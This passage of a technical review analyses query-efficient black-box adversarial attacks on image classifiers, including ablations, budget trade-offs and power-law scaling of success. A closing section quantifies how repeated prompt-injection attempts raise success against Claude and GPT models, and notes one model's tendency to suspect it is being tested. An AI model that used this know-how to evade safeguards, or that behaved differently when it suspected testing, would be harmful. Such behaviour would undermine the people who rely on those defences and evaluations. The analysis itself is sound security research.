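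Momentum is a more plausible explanation for the performance of the version that searches a smaller space, of 9,408 dimensions. By the same calculation, momentum would begin to matter after about 15,000 queries for a space of that size. The longest targeted runs used more queries than that, and this version did best against its rivals in those runs.

Xu and colleagues argue instead that looking ahead makes the search more stable and less likely to get stuck at a direction that is only locally best. Sign-OPT's slow progress in targeted attacks on the Swin Transformer, from 25.27 to 19.95 over its last 10,000 queries, would fit that explanation, but a line search that settles for very short steps would produce the same pattern.

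### Whether the 1/T² guarantee covers real networks

Xu and colleagues prove that an idealized version of their algorithm has an error of order 1/T², while their bound for a version of Sign-OPT is of order (ln T)/T. They assume that g is smooth and convex, but in ray search g can't be convex in any useful case, whatever the classifier.

If g were convex, the boundary would be equally far away in every direction, because g depends only on the direction of θ and not on its length. Take any two directions θ and φ, and suppose that g is finite and continuous between them. As t grows, θ + tφ turns towards φ, so g(θ + tφ) approaches g(φ) and stays bounded. A convex function that stays bounded along an endless line like this can't rise anywhere on it, so g(φ) is at most g(θ). Swapping the two directions gives the opposite inequality, so the two distances are equal, and the attacker would gain nothing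 by searching for a better direction.

Wherever g is smooth and has a nonzero gradient, it curves downwards along some line, so it isn't convex even in a small neighbourhood. The theorem therefore doesn't apply at any point where the attack can still use a gradient to make progress. Momentum could still help in ray search. For a flat boundary, g is convex if the part of θ perpendicular to the boundary is fixed, and a guarantee for such a restricted search might be possible. That would be a different theorem, though, and the evidence for ARS-OPT itself is experimental.

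Smoothness is also doubtful, particularly in targeted attacks. Many rays never reach the target class, and g is infinite for those rays. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how often rays that change every pixel value by the same amount reach the target class. For 5,000 ImageNet photographs, they took the signs of the difference between the photograph and an image of the target class, and checked 200 distances along the ray in that direction. Only 10.1% of these rays reached the target class on a DenseNet-121 classifier. When that image came from some other class instead, 0.5% did.

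On most of these rays, the attacker has no finite distance to improve and no slope to measure. ARS-OPT avoids this at the start by pointing its first ray at an image of the target class, which keeps the sizes of the differences between the two images as well as their signs. Yuan and colleagues consider finding a first working direction a major bottleneck for attacks limited to equal changes in every pixel. Such an attack has to find one before momentum or a better step can save queries.

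## How much each ingredient saves in attacks that see only labels

Many label-only attacks combine an adaptive step size, restricted search directions and some record of earlier query results, so ablations are the best guide to which of these saves queries. The most useful ablations are those of AHA, a descendant of the Boundary Attack, because it uses all three.

### AHA's memory and step rule

*Aha! Adaptive History-driven Attack for Decision-based Black-box Models* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack designed mainly for targeted use. It starts from a photograph of the target class and makes one query per iteration. Each proposal moves the image αD towards the original photograph and βD in a random direction, where D is the current distance to the original. The attack accepts the move if the model still returns the target label.

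The memory is a vector μ, which starts at zero and is the centre of the distribution from which the attack draws its random directions. After trying a direction η, the attack updates μ:

μ ← 0.99μ + 0.01η after a success

μ ← 0.99μ − 0.01η after a failure

New directions therefore lean towards those that worked and away from those that failed. The Evolutionary Attack, by contrast, learns only how much to vary each coordinate and learns nothing about directions from failures.

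The direction η is μ plus fresh noise z, so the update gives μ + 0.01z after a success and 0.98μ − 0.01z after a failure. Only failures erase memory, by 2% each. At AHA's best success rate, just under 30% of queries, old information loses half its weight in about 50 queries, compared with hundreds or thousands in the Evolutionary Attack.

The memory also makes up well under 1% of the squared length of a typical direction. It can still matter, because a slight bias in every proposal adds up along the one direction that crosses the boundary. By a rough calculation for a flat boundary, the memory could at most double the share of steps that succeed, from about 15% to 30%.

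The step rule adjusts α every 30 queries and leaves β at 0.01. For each query, the attack compares the actual reduction in distance with the expected one, which is the part of the move that points straight at the original. It divides the smaller of the two by the larger, ignoring their signs, and counts a failure as zero. With r̄ as the average of these ratios,

α ← α · (r̄ + 0.8)².

The step grows when r̄ is above 0.2 and shrinks when it is below. If every success had a ratio of 1, r̄ would be the success rate, and this would be a version of the one-fifth rule. Most successes probably have a ratio close to 1. The actual reduction falls short of the expected one because the random part of the move goes sideways, but with β at 0.01 the shortfall is only about 0.005% of the distance. The ratio is still about 0.95 when α is 0.001, and drops to a half only when α has shrunk to 0.0001.

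### What each part of AHA contributes

AHA also uses subspace sampling. It draws its directions on a grid a quarter of the image's width and height, then enlarges them. Li and colleagues ran the following versions on 100 pairs of ImageNet photographs. The table gives the mean ℓ2 distortion after 20,000 queries.

| Version | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | 6.203 | 10.976 |
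| One-fifth rule for the step | 6.638 | 11.507 |
| Memory of failures only | 6.950 | not reported |
| Memory of successes only | 7.465 | not reported |
| No subspace sampling | 10.823 | 22.196 |
| Step rule with 0.6 in place of 0.8 | 20.813 | 29.989 |

Of the ingredients removed completely in the tests, subspace sampling has by far the largest effect. Without it, the final distortion is 74% higher on ResNet-50 and twice as high on Inception v3. Smooth wave patterns worked about as well as the coarse grid, but combining the two restrictions gave a final distortion of 16.200 on ResNet-50, worse than using neither, presumably because the combination left too few patterns for a targeted attack.

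The ratio helps much less. The closest test of it is a variant that multiplies α by exp(r̄ − 0.2), which is the one-fifth rule, as Li and colleagues describe it, with r̄ in place of the success rate. This substitution lowered the distortion by 7% on ResNet-50 and 2% on Inception v3.

The rule's target ratio matters far more than the exact form of its formula. Four variants of the formula balance at an average ratio of 0.2, and their results on ResNet-50 all lie between 6.154 and 6.396. Moving the balance point to 0.1 gives 9.643, 0.3 gives 8.329, and 0.4 gives the 20.813 in the table. The 0.4 setting probably fails because shrinking α eventually lowers the ratio too, so the rule keeps shrinking the step until a built-in reset stops it. None of the tests uses a fixed step, so they don't measure how much the rule saves over one.

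No run removes memory altogether either, so its total contribution is unknown. Adding successes to a memory of failures lowered the distortion by 11%, and adding failures to a memory of successes lowered it by 17%. Li and colleagues conclude that failures are more informative because there are more of them. The difference may also come from forgetting. If the version with successes only skipped the update after each failure, it would have accumulated old directions throughout the run without forgetting any.

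The Evolutionary Attack also uses the one-fifth rule and a coarse grid, so comparing it with AHA gives a rough comparison of two kinds of memory. On ResNet-50, the Evolutionary Attack reached 8.238 and AHA with the one-fifth rule reached 6.638, which is 19% lower. On Inception v3 the difference was 21%. This suggests that storing directions works better than storing variances, though the two attacks also accept different moves and change different numbers of coordinates.

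### The claim of a 24.3% improvement

The abstract of *Aha!* claims perturbations at least 24.3% smaller on average than those of earlier attacks with the same number of queries. For ImageNet, that figure compares AHA with the Evolutionary Attack, which the paper calls the second-best method on all three classifiers, but this is true only for ResNet-50. AHA's perturbations were about 9% smaller than SurFree's on VGG-16 (6.013 versus 6.579) and 22% smaller on Inception v3. SurFree is a simpler attack that chooses its directions well without using a learned distribution, and on VGG-16 it came close to matching AHA.

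AHA's success rate rose clearly above the others only after nearly 10,000 queries, where success means an ℓ2 distortion below about 12.3 on a 224 × 224 image. The Biased Boundary Attack, which is biased toward smooth noise and has no memory of directions, did well at the start. By 20,000 queries, it had succeeded on 64% of pairs on ResNet-50, compared with 96% for AHA.

AHA's advantage can disappear on small images. With 50,000 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, HopSkipJumpAttack reached a mean distortion of 0.268 and AHA 0.319. But when the classifier first reduced the number of distinct pixel values, HopSkipJumpAttack's distortion rose to 6.193, while AHA's was 1.021. This is consistent with HopSkipJumpAttack's tiny sampling radius, because rounding erases the differences between its probes. AHA's longer moves survive the rounding, so part of its lead on such models comes from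 the length of those moves rather than from memory.

### More generations from the same budget

DACES, by Duwe and colleagues, adapts both its step size and a distribution of directions using CMA-ES, the evolution strategy that the Evolutionary Attack simplifies. In each generation it draws 23 candidate changes on a coarse grid and moves the centre of the distribution towards the best ones, giving the most weight to those that produce misclassified images close to the original. It learns a variance for each coordinate but no covariances.

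Querying all 23 candidates every time would use up the budget quickly. The attack can calculate each candidate's distance from the original without a query, so it ranks them by distance and queries only the ones that matter most:

1. It begins by querying only the closest candidate and assumes that the model misclassifies the rest.
2. Once the model has classified a closest candidate correctly, the attack queries the closest six, which have about 88% of the weight in the next update.
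3. When the model classifies at least three quarters of those six correctly, the attack queries the whole population. It can later return to querying six.

With 30,000 queries, a version of DACES that draws 21 candidates per generation ran for an average of 2,575 generations per image, 80% more than the 1,428 it could have run if it had queried every candidate. Each generation also used fewer answers, so the 80% measures extra iterations rather than saved queries. It is more relevant that a version that always queried the whole population did worse at nearly every budget.

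DACES also starts differently, centring its search on the original photograph and multiplying the step by about 1.5 each generation until some candidate fools the model. On ResNet-50, a candidate always did so within three generations. Removing this initial search made the attack worse up to about 10,000 queries and hardly affected it afterwards.

The ablations don't freeze the variances or fix the step, so they can't show how many queries either kind of adaptation saves. The Evolutionary Attack also learns variances, but averaged over seven ImageNet classifiers, DACES's median distortion was 52% lower than the Evolutionary Attack's after 1,000 queries, 38% lower after 10,000 and 10% lower after 30,000. Neither attack has much history early on, so the large early lead suggests that DACES benefits more from its starting procedure and larger population than from memory.

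Tuning may also have helped DACES. Duwe and colleagues used an automatic search to find parameters that minimised the area under its distortion curve, and then compared attacks by the same measure. The other attacks kept their original settings. After 10,000 queries, though, DACES performed about as well with default settings as with tuned ones, so tuning can explain only an early lead.

### A closer start needs a matching search

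An attack can save queries before it has any earlier answers to use. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DPAttack, which builds on ADBA. Like ADBA, it searches over plus and minus signs, but it derives the first signs from the photograph instead of making them all positive.

The method divides the image into small blocks, measures how strongly each wave frequency varies from block to block, and draws random noise with the same mix of frequencies. The signs of that noise give the starting direction without using any queries. On ResNet-50, the median distance to the boundary along such a direction was 0.069, compared with about 0.34 for Gaussian noise. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, the typical attack therefore has only a small distance left to remove when the search begins.

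Liu and colleagues justify this start by arguing that models are most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in ordinary pictures. Their measurements support this for a vision transformer, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.93. For ResNet-50, the correlation is only 0.03 in the brightness channel, the channel to which all the models were most sensitive. The explanation therefore doesn't fit ResNet-50 well, even though the start works on it.

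The new starting direction is made of small patches, and the values within each patch share a sign. ADBA's search divides the list of pixel values into equal blocks that cut across these patches, so flipping a block can reverse correct signs along with wrong ones. DPAttack groups neighbouring values that share a sign into runs and flips whole runs. On a 224 × 224 image, this leaves about 6,000 to 20,000 runs to search instead of 150,528 individual values.

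An ablation varies the starting direction and the search separately. The table shows success rates within 500 queries on a vision transformer and a hardened WideResNet-50. The combined start compares the frequency-based direction with one based on random coloured squares and keeps the one closer to the boundary.

| Start | Transformer, ADBA's search | Transformer, search by runs | Hardened model, ADBA's search | Hardened model, search by runs |
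|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 52.5% | 70.5% | 16.5% | 42.0% |
| All signs positive | 75.5% | 75.5% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Frequency-based | 75.5% | 85.5% | 28.5% | 47.0% |
| Combined | 77.0% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

With ADBA's search, the frequency-based start was no better than an all-positive start on the transformer and much worse on the hardened model. Searching by runs doesn't help an all-positive start either, because the whole picture is then a single run and the search is identical to ADBA's. The 10-point gain on the transformer appeared only when Liu and colleagues changed both the start and the search, so it makes little sense to credit each with a fixed share of the savings.

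The ingredients' relative importance also depends on the query budget. On the transformer, replacing the run-based search with ADBA's search lowered the success rate by at most 2.5 points up to 100 queries, but by 11 points at 300. Nearly all of the early successes therefore depend on the start. DPAttack also stores one earlier successful direction to compare with later candidates, but the main ablations don't test this memory.

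The overall gain is largest when the query budget is smallest. On ResNet-50, DPAttack succeeded on 55.0% of images within 50 queries and ADBA on 22.5%, but by 1,000 queries the rates were 97.5% and 93.5%. On a large CLIP model, the gap was still wide at 1,000 queries, with DPAttack at 78.5% and ADBA at 61.0%. On four commercial image-labelling services, DPAttack succeeded on 75% to 100% of images with an average of about 20 queries, while ADBA succeeded on 33% to 83%. However, changing the top label on such services is easier when several labels fit the same picture.

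Small differences in these results mean little because each success rate comes from 200 images and each budget must have had its own run. HopSkipJumpAttack's rate fell from 23.0% at 3,000 queries to 21.0% at 5,000, which could not happen within a single run.

### Finding a direction that reaches the target class

GuidedRay, the attack by Yuan and colleagues, first looks for one of the rare directions that reach the target class. It randomly alters a photograph of the target class by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or shifting its colours. The signs of the difference between the altered photograph and the image being attacked give a candidate direction. The attack tests each candidate with one query at a single distance and discards it if the model doesn't return the target label. Once a candidate succeeds, the attack uses the block-flipping search from RayS to shorten the distance.

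In one ablation, Yuan and colleagues replaced that search with random block flips. The table shows targeted success rates on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03.

| Start | Refinement | 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | RayS | 5.2% | 14.1% | 32.3% | 38.9% |
| GuidedRay | Random flips | 5.5% | 14.9% | 51.3% | 69.5% |
| GuidedRay | RayS | 14.4% | 31.3% | 69.5% | 81.0% |

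At 500 and 1,000 queries, a good start with a crude search did about as well as a poor start with a good search, and combining the good start with the good search more than doubled the success rate. By 5,000 queries, the start mattered much more than the search. On CIFAR-100, where the target is one of 100 classes, the new start raised the success rate of RayS at 5,000 queries from 3.0% to 30.4%. With random flips instead of RayS refinement, the new start reached 23.2%. Starting from a single unaltered target photograph improved RayS only modestly, so most of the gain came from trying many varied directions.

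The cleanest test changes only the number of target-class photographs the attacker has. On ImageNet, increasing that number from one to 30 raised the success rate within 5,000 queries from 40.2% to 77.4%. These attacks used an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2, which allows a plainly visible change to every pixel. With one photograph, the attack found a working direction for 42.0% of images within 10,000 queries and eventually succeeded on nearly as many. Because almost every attack that finds a direction at such a loose limit goes on to succeed, a better step or memory during refinement could add very little.

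Yuan and colleagues say that the one-query test accepts 47.2% of directions on ImageNet, but when they scanned whole rays, only about a tenth of directions ever reached the target class. The 47.2% should be read differently, perhaps as the share of working directions that the test recognises. If nearly half of all candidates passed, finding one would take about two queries, not the thousands that the attack used on average.

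The start helps much less in untargeted attacks, where GuidedRay builds its candidates from Gaussian noise. On ImageNet, GuidedRay stayed within about one percentage point of RayS at every budget from 500 to 5,000 queries. This agrees with the DPAttack ablation, where starting from Gaussian noise was no better than starting from all positive signs.

### Measurements by authors with no stake

Researchers want their own attack to rank well, but they care much less about how the older attacks they compare it with rank against each other. The baseline results in newer papers are therefore a partly independent check on earlier claims.

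Two papers report similar query savings for ADBA over RayS, although their absolute counts differ by more than a factor of two. On ResNet-50 with a limit of 0.05, Liu and colleagues found that both attacks succeeded on every image within 5,000 queries, and that ADBA's mean query count was 52% lower and its median 61% lower. *ADBA* itself reports savings of 45% and 62% on that classifier. Comparing directions without measuring their exact distances therefore seems to save about half the queries. In Liu and colleagues' test, TtBA, the later attack by the team behind ADBA, succeeded on only 67.5% of images.

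The Evolutionary Attack also beat HopSkipJumpAttack under similar conditions in both studies. On ImageNet, its distortion on ResNet-50 was about a third lower in Li and colleagues' targeted tests after 20,000 queries. In Duwe and colleagues' untargeted tests, it was far behind after 1,000 queries and slightly ahead on ResNet-50 after 30,000. On small images, HopSkipJumpAttack won in both studies against undefended convolutional classifiers. The Evolutionary Attack restricts its search to a coarse grid on large images, while HopSkipJumpAttack searches the full space, so subspace sampling could explain this pattern at least as well as memory does.

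QEBA adds subspace sampling to HopSkipJumpAttack, so comparing the two attacks is a more direct check. In Li and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, QEBA had 28% less area under the distortion curve, but the final distortions were almost equal, at 12.074 and 12.009. On Inception v3, which takes images with more pixels, QEBA's final distortion was 38% lower. Restricting the directions clearly speeds up the early part of a run, but its effect on the final result varies between attacks and classifiers.

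HopSkipJumpAttack's results under ℓ∞ limits look as doubtful here as they did in *ADBA*. In Liu and colleagues' test, its success rate rose only from 15.0% at 100 queries to 21.0% at 5,000. An attack that keeps reducing its distortion should improve more than this. Unsuitable settings, such as using the ℓ2 version for an ℓ∞ test, would explain the small increase. Large leads over HopSkipJumpAttack in such tests are therefore weak evidence that any particular ingredient helps.

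The best attack also varies from image to image. Duwe and colleagues tested attacks on 200 photographs for each of seven ImageNet classifiers, or 1,400 cases. After 30,000 queries, CGBA had the smallest distortion in 530 cases, DACES in 500, the Evolutionary Attack in 258, HopSkipJumpAttack in 111 and the Triangle Attack in only one. After 1,000 queries, however, the Triangle Attack had the lowest median distortion on six of the seven classifiers.

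## What a larger query budget buys

Halving the queries an attack needs on every image has the same effect on its success rate as doubling its budget. The faster attack achieves with 5,000 queries what the slower one achieves with 10,000. It also succeeds on more images when the slower attack needs slightly more queries than the budget allows on many of them, but it only succeeds sooner when both attacks would succeed on nearly every image within the budget.

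In tests on Inception v3 under an ℓ2 limit, with a budget of 10,000 queries, Ilyas and colleagues found that NES failed on 34.4% of images and their attack with both priors failed on 15.5%. NES therefore failed on about 19 more images in every 100. The test doesn't show whether it would have succeeded on them with more queries.

### Independent tries on unequal inputs

Suppose every query is a separate try that succeeds with probability p. All Q tries fail with probability (1 − p)^Q, so

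success within Q queries = 1 − (1 − p)^Q.

Inputs differ in difficulty, however. The table assumes that half of them have p = 0.01 and the other half p = 0.0001.

| Query budget per input | Easy half | Hard half | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 32% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| 20,000 | 100% | 86% | 93% |

At first, raising the success rate by one percentage point takes 3 extra queries of budget per input. It takes 40 when the budget is between 100 and 1,000 queries, and more than 300 between 1,000 and 10,000. Returns diminish because attacks succeed on the easy inputs early, so the remaining inputs are harder.

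The hard half of the inputs also accounts for 99% of the mean query count. An easy input takes 100 queries on average and a hard one takes 10,000, so the overall mean is 5,050, while the median is only about 340.

Halving the number of queries an attack needs raises its success rate by very different amounts at different budgets. At 1,000 queries, the rate rises from 55% to 59%, because the attack already succeeds on the easy inputs and the hard ones still need far more queries than the budget allows. At 10,000, it rises from 82% to 93%. With an unlimited budget, halving the queries only saves time.

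Most image attacks use the results of earlier queries to choose the next one, so the queries aren't independent tries. The formula fits best when an attacker repeats a complete attempt from a fresh start. Returns still diminish without independence, because any mixture of easy and hard inputs produces that effect.

### How hard inputs produce power laws

When inputs vary widely in difficulty, the overall success rate can follow a simple curve that no single input follows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined data on repeated attempts to make language models from 2024 or earlier comply with 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all the prompts, success improved much more slowly, and for most models it followed a power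 law.

After k tries, nearly all inputs with p well above 1/k have fallen, and nearly all with p well below 1/k remain. The share that remains is therefore roughly the share of inputs with p below 1/k. If the density of inputs near p = 0 is C·p^(b−1), for constants C and b, then

share still unsolved after k tries ≈ C · Γ(b) · k^(−b),

where Γ(b) is a number that depends only on b. With b = 1, ten times as many tries cut the unsolved share to a tenth. With b = 0.3 they only halve it. Schaeffer and colleagues state the law for the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is nearly equal to the unsolved share once most inputs have fallen. They also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the success rate implies this kind of tail.

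The mixture of two groups above doesn't produce a power law in the long run, because it contains no input harder than p = 0.0001. Similarly, in the data, every prompt eventually succeeded against the small model Llama 3 8B, and the overall success rate rose faster than any power law.

A heavy tail also makes the mean number of queries meaningless without a cap. An input with success probability p takes 1/p tries on average, and the average of 1/p over all inputs is infinite when b is 1 or less. The reported mean then depends on the cap, as well as on the selection effects of leaving out failures.

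Schaeffer and colleagues use the link between tail and curve to forecast success at large budgets from a smaller experiment. They fit a distribution to the success probabilities of single attempts instead of extending the curve. On artificial data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error about tenfold. However, an experiment with 10,000 tries per input can't distinguish p = 0.00001 from p = 0. The fitted distribution relies on an assumption about such inputs, so the forecast is least reliable for the inputs that determine whether more queries would put anyone new at risk.

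### Trading distortion for queries

A looser distortion limit makes every input easier to attack, so an attacker can use fewer queries by accepting a more visible change. Bai and colleagues plotted their attack's success against query budget at several ℓ∞ limits on about 200 MNIST digits. With a limit of 0.3, the attack succeeded on 98% of the digits within 1,000 queries. With a limit of 0.2 and the same other settings, it had reached 98% by 7,000 queries. The tighter limit therefore required up to seven times the query budget for the same success rate.

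They also varied the number of queries behind each step, keeping the limit at 0.2 and the budget at 7,000.

| Queries per step | Success rate | Mean queries | ℓ2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.0% | 723 | 4.37 |
| 20 | 98.5% | 786 | 3.95 |
| 30 | 99.0% | 940 | 3.67 |
| 50 | 99.0% | 1,203 | 3.33 |

Using 10 queries per step instead of 50 reduced the mean query count by 40% but increased the final ℓ2 distortion by 31%. The success rates differ by only about two images of digits, too few to show that small batches fail more often. Small batches are probably better for an attacker who only has to stay within the ℓ∞ limit, and larger ones for an attacker who wants an inconspicuous change.

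### Why the best attack changes with the budget

Suppose one attack has a success probability of 0.005 per query on 60% of images and can't solve the rest, while another has a probability of 0.0005 per query on every image. After 500 queries, the first has solved 55% of the images and the second 22%. They are level after about 1,800 queries. After 20,000, the first is still at 60% and the second has solved nearly every image.

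Attacks that search only smooth directions, such as SimBA-DCT, can behave like the first one. AHA is more like the second, since it clearly outperforms simpler attacks only after nearly 10,000 queries.

Results for the bandit attack suggest that rankings also depend on the goal. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) reports that, in targeted attacks on ImageNet photographs, the bandit attack succeeded on 88% of images with a mean of 51,745 queries, while NES succeeded on all of them with 18,797. Bai and colleagues found the reverse order. Both attacks succeeded on every image, but the bandit attack took 25,341 queries and NES took 33,360. The first test used a DenseNet and targeted the model's least likely label, while the second used Inception v3 and a random label. The bandit attack's lead over NES in untargeted attacks therefore may not hold in targeted attacks, which take ten times as many queries.

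### Dividing a budget among many inputs

An attacker who has many inputs and doesn't mind which ones the attack succeeds on can avoid spending most of the queries that the hard ones need. Suppose the attacker has 1,000 inputs with the half-and-half mixture above and 100,000 queries in total. Working on one input at a time until the attack succeeds yields about 20 successes, while repeatedly cycling through the unsolved inputs, one query each, yields about 370.

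Taking turns is the best policy in this model because each failure makes it more likely that an input is hard. The input with the fewest failures has the best chance on the next query. Real attacks, however, make gradual progress and rarely succeed on their first few queries, so switching after every query would be too early, and the attacker needs some other sign of which inputs are easy.

*Hybrid Batch Attacks* tested such signs on 1,000 photographs and a hardened CIFAR-10 classifier. The attack was AutoZOOM, a descendant of ZOO that searches a compressed version of the image. One strategy took the photographs in random order and continued with each until AutoZOOM succeeded or had used 4,000 queries. The other started with the photographs that had the lowest loss, meaning those the classifier was closest to getting wrong.

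| Order of attack | Total queries for 10 successes | Total queries for 100 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 25,005 | 261,883 |
| Lowest loss first | 1,070 | 3,502 |
| Perfect foresight | 34 | 2,002 |

Measuring the loss takes one query per photograph, which presumably accounts for 1,000 of the 1,070 queries and leaves about 70 for the ten successful attacks. The saving over random order is partly due to a weak baseline, since an attacker could also have used fewer than 25,005 queries by giving up sooner on difficult photographs. Ordering by loss doesn't always help, either. On 100 ImageNet photographs, it increased the number of queries needed for the first success from 22,178 to 32,490.

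An attacker can use surrogate models to find the easy inputs with fewer queries. They make an adversarial version of every photograph on the surrogates and try each once on the target before starting any long attack. On the hardened CIFAR-10 classifier, ten successes took 24,054 queries when the attacker ran a long attack on each failed photograph before moving on to the next. Trying every photograph once first reduced this to 101 in random order, and to 20 when the attacker started with the photographs that had been easiest to attack on the surrogates.

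Dividing the budget this way puts most of the risk on inputs that are easy to attack. It doesn't help an attacker who has to get one particular image past the classifier.

### Hardened models

When a classifier is trained on adversarial examples, many images take more queries to attack, and others are beyond any known attack. Most queries are then spent on attacks that fail. Against a hardened MNIST classifier tested in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, AutoZOOM succeeded on 7.5% of digits with a limit of 4,000 queries each. Nearly all the remaining digits used the full 4,000, so the attack averaged about 50,000 queries per success. The classifier kept more than 88% accuracy even against the best white-box attacks, so no attack was known to succeed on more than about 12% of the digits.

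More recent classifiers show the same effect on ImageNet. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024, later updated) tested 13 black-box attacks on up to 5,000 photographs with a strict ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. The table includes two of these attacks. BASES uses the target's outputs only to adjust the weights of its ten surrogates. AutoAttack, which has full access to the target's gradients, shows roughly how many images are vulnerable at all.

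| Target | Square Attack | BASES | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 79.0% | 81.1% | – |
| ResNet-50, hardened | 16.1% | 2.8% | 43.8% |
| Swin-L, a large hardened transformer | 8.7% | 1.3% | 26.0% |

On the hardened ResNet-50, Square Attack succeeded on about 16% of images. AutoAttack found adversarial examples for another 28% that Square Attack missed, and a larger query budget or a better black-box attack might find those too. For the remaining 56%, neither attack found one within the limit, so there may be none to find, even with more queries.

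Djilani and colleagues also doubled the query budgets of two attacks. On the hardened ResNet-50, the success rate of BASES rose only from 13.8% to 14.1%, while that of TREMBA, which searches the internal variables of an image generator trained on surrogates, rose from 32.7% to 37.8%. These runs must have used a looser distortion limit, since the starting rates are far higher than those at 4/255. On the undefended model, both attacks already succeeded more than 99% of the time, so they had almost no room to improve.

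Doubling the query budget gains TREMBA five points, which is not negligible, although *RobustBlack* calls the effect of doubling negligible. Still, success rises slowly with the budget. If TREMBA's two results lay on a power law of the kind that Schaeffer and colleagues describe, reaching 90% would take about 60,000 times the doubled budget. Two results can't establish a power law, so that figure is only an illustration. BASES probably has a ceiling that more queries can't raise, because adjusting the weights can't produce changes that its surrogates don't support.

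Changing the surrogates helped BASES more than doubling its queries did. When Djilani and colleagues added hardened surrogates, its success on the Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6% at the original limit of 4/255. That was the best result of any adapted attack on this model, but less than half of AutoAttack's 26.0%. The improvement may be due to gradient similarity, since they found that the gradients of hardened models resemble each other more than they resemble those of ordinary models. The same change reduced BASES's success on the undefended ResNet-50 from 81.1% to 17.9%, so an attacker has to know or find out whether the target is hardened.

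A looser distortion limit may also help, but the evidence is inconsistent. *RobustBlack* reports a 79% success rate for Square Attack on the hardened ResNet-50 when the limit is 16/255 and the query budget is doubled. But it also describes TREMBA as the only attack to rise above 30% at very large limits, and it reports almost the same rate, 79.04%, for Square Attack on the undefended model at 4/255. The 79% figure for the hardened model may therefore be a mistake.

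### Repeated attempts on language models

Language model developers report attack success after several attempts mainly for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads while working, such as a web page. The published rates in the table come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* for Opus 4.5, VentureBeat for Opus 4.6, and Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column applies the formula for independent tries, as if every scenario were equally hard.

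| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Formula with equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | 38% after 10, 99% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | practically 100% after 200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% after 15 |

All the measured rates are below the formula's predictions, as expected if some scenarios are much harder than others. The three results for Opus 4.5 fit a power law with b around 0.4 fairly well. Extending it would give a rate of about 82% after 1,000 attempts, though three points are weak support for this forecast.

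The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. After 200 attempts, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards.

Later models do much better. According to Anthropic's figures, which Schneier quotes, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% to 43.9% for the GPT-5.6 models. Anthropic is comparing its own product with its competitors', but the test comes from an outside security firm, Gray Swan. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the rate for Opus 4.8 had been 5.5%, and no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios are a fair sample, up to about 2.3% of similar ones could still be vulnerable.

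Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 more often suspects that it is being tested than other recent Claude models do, which Anthropic thinks makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

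An attack's success rate per attempt can be much lower than the rate a persistent attacker would achieve. For Opus 4.5 in a browser with improved safeguards, Anthropic reports an attack success rate of 1.4%, based on thousands of attempts. If that is the average chance per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts on each scenario could succeed at least once in anywhere from 1.4% to 76% of scenarios. The result would be 1.4% if attacks always worked in a few scenarios and never in the rest, and 76% if all scenarios were equally vulnerable.

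Other developers publish less. According to a VentureBeat comparison, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score against known attacks, Google published no prompt injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta's test did not show how attack success grows with repeated attempts.

Unlike image queries, these attempts have no distortion limit, and the same text can fail once and succeed the next time because a language model's output is usually partly random. The attacker typically sees at most what the model wrote or did, which is closer to a label than to a confidence score, and the published rates don't show how much the attacker learned between attempts. Each attempt is also a complete attack that might succeed by itself, while most image queries only help the attacker choose the next one. HopSkipJumpAttack, for example, hasn't finished its first binary search after 15 queries.
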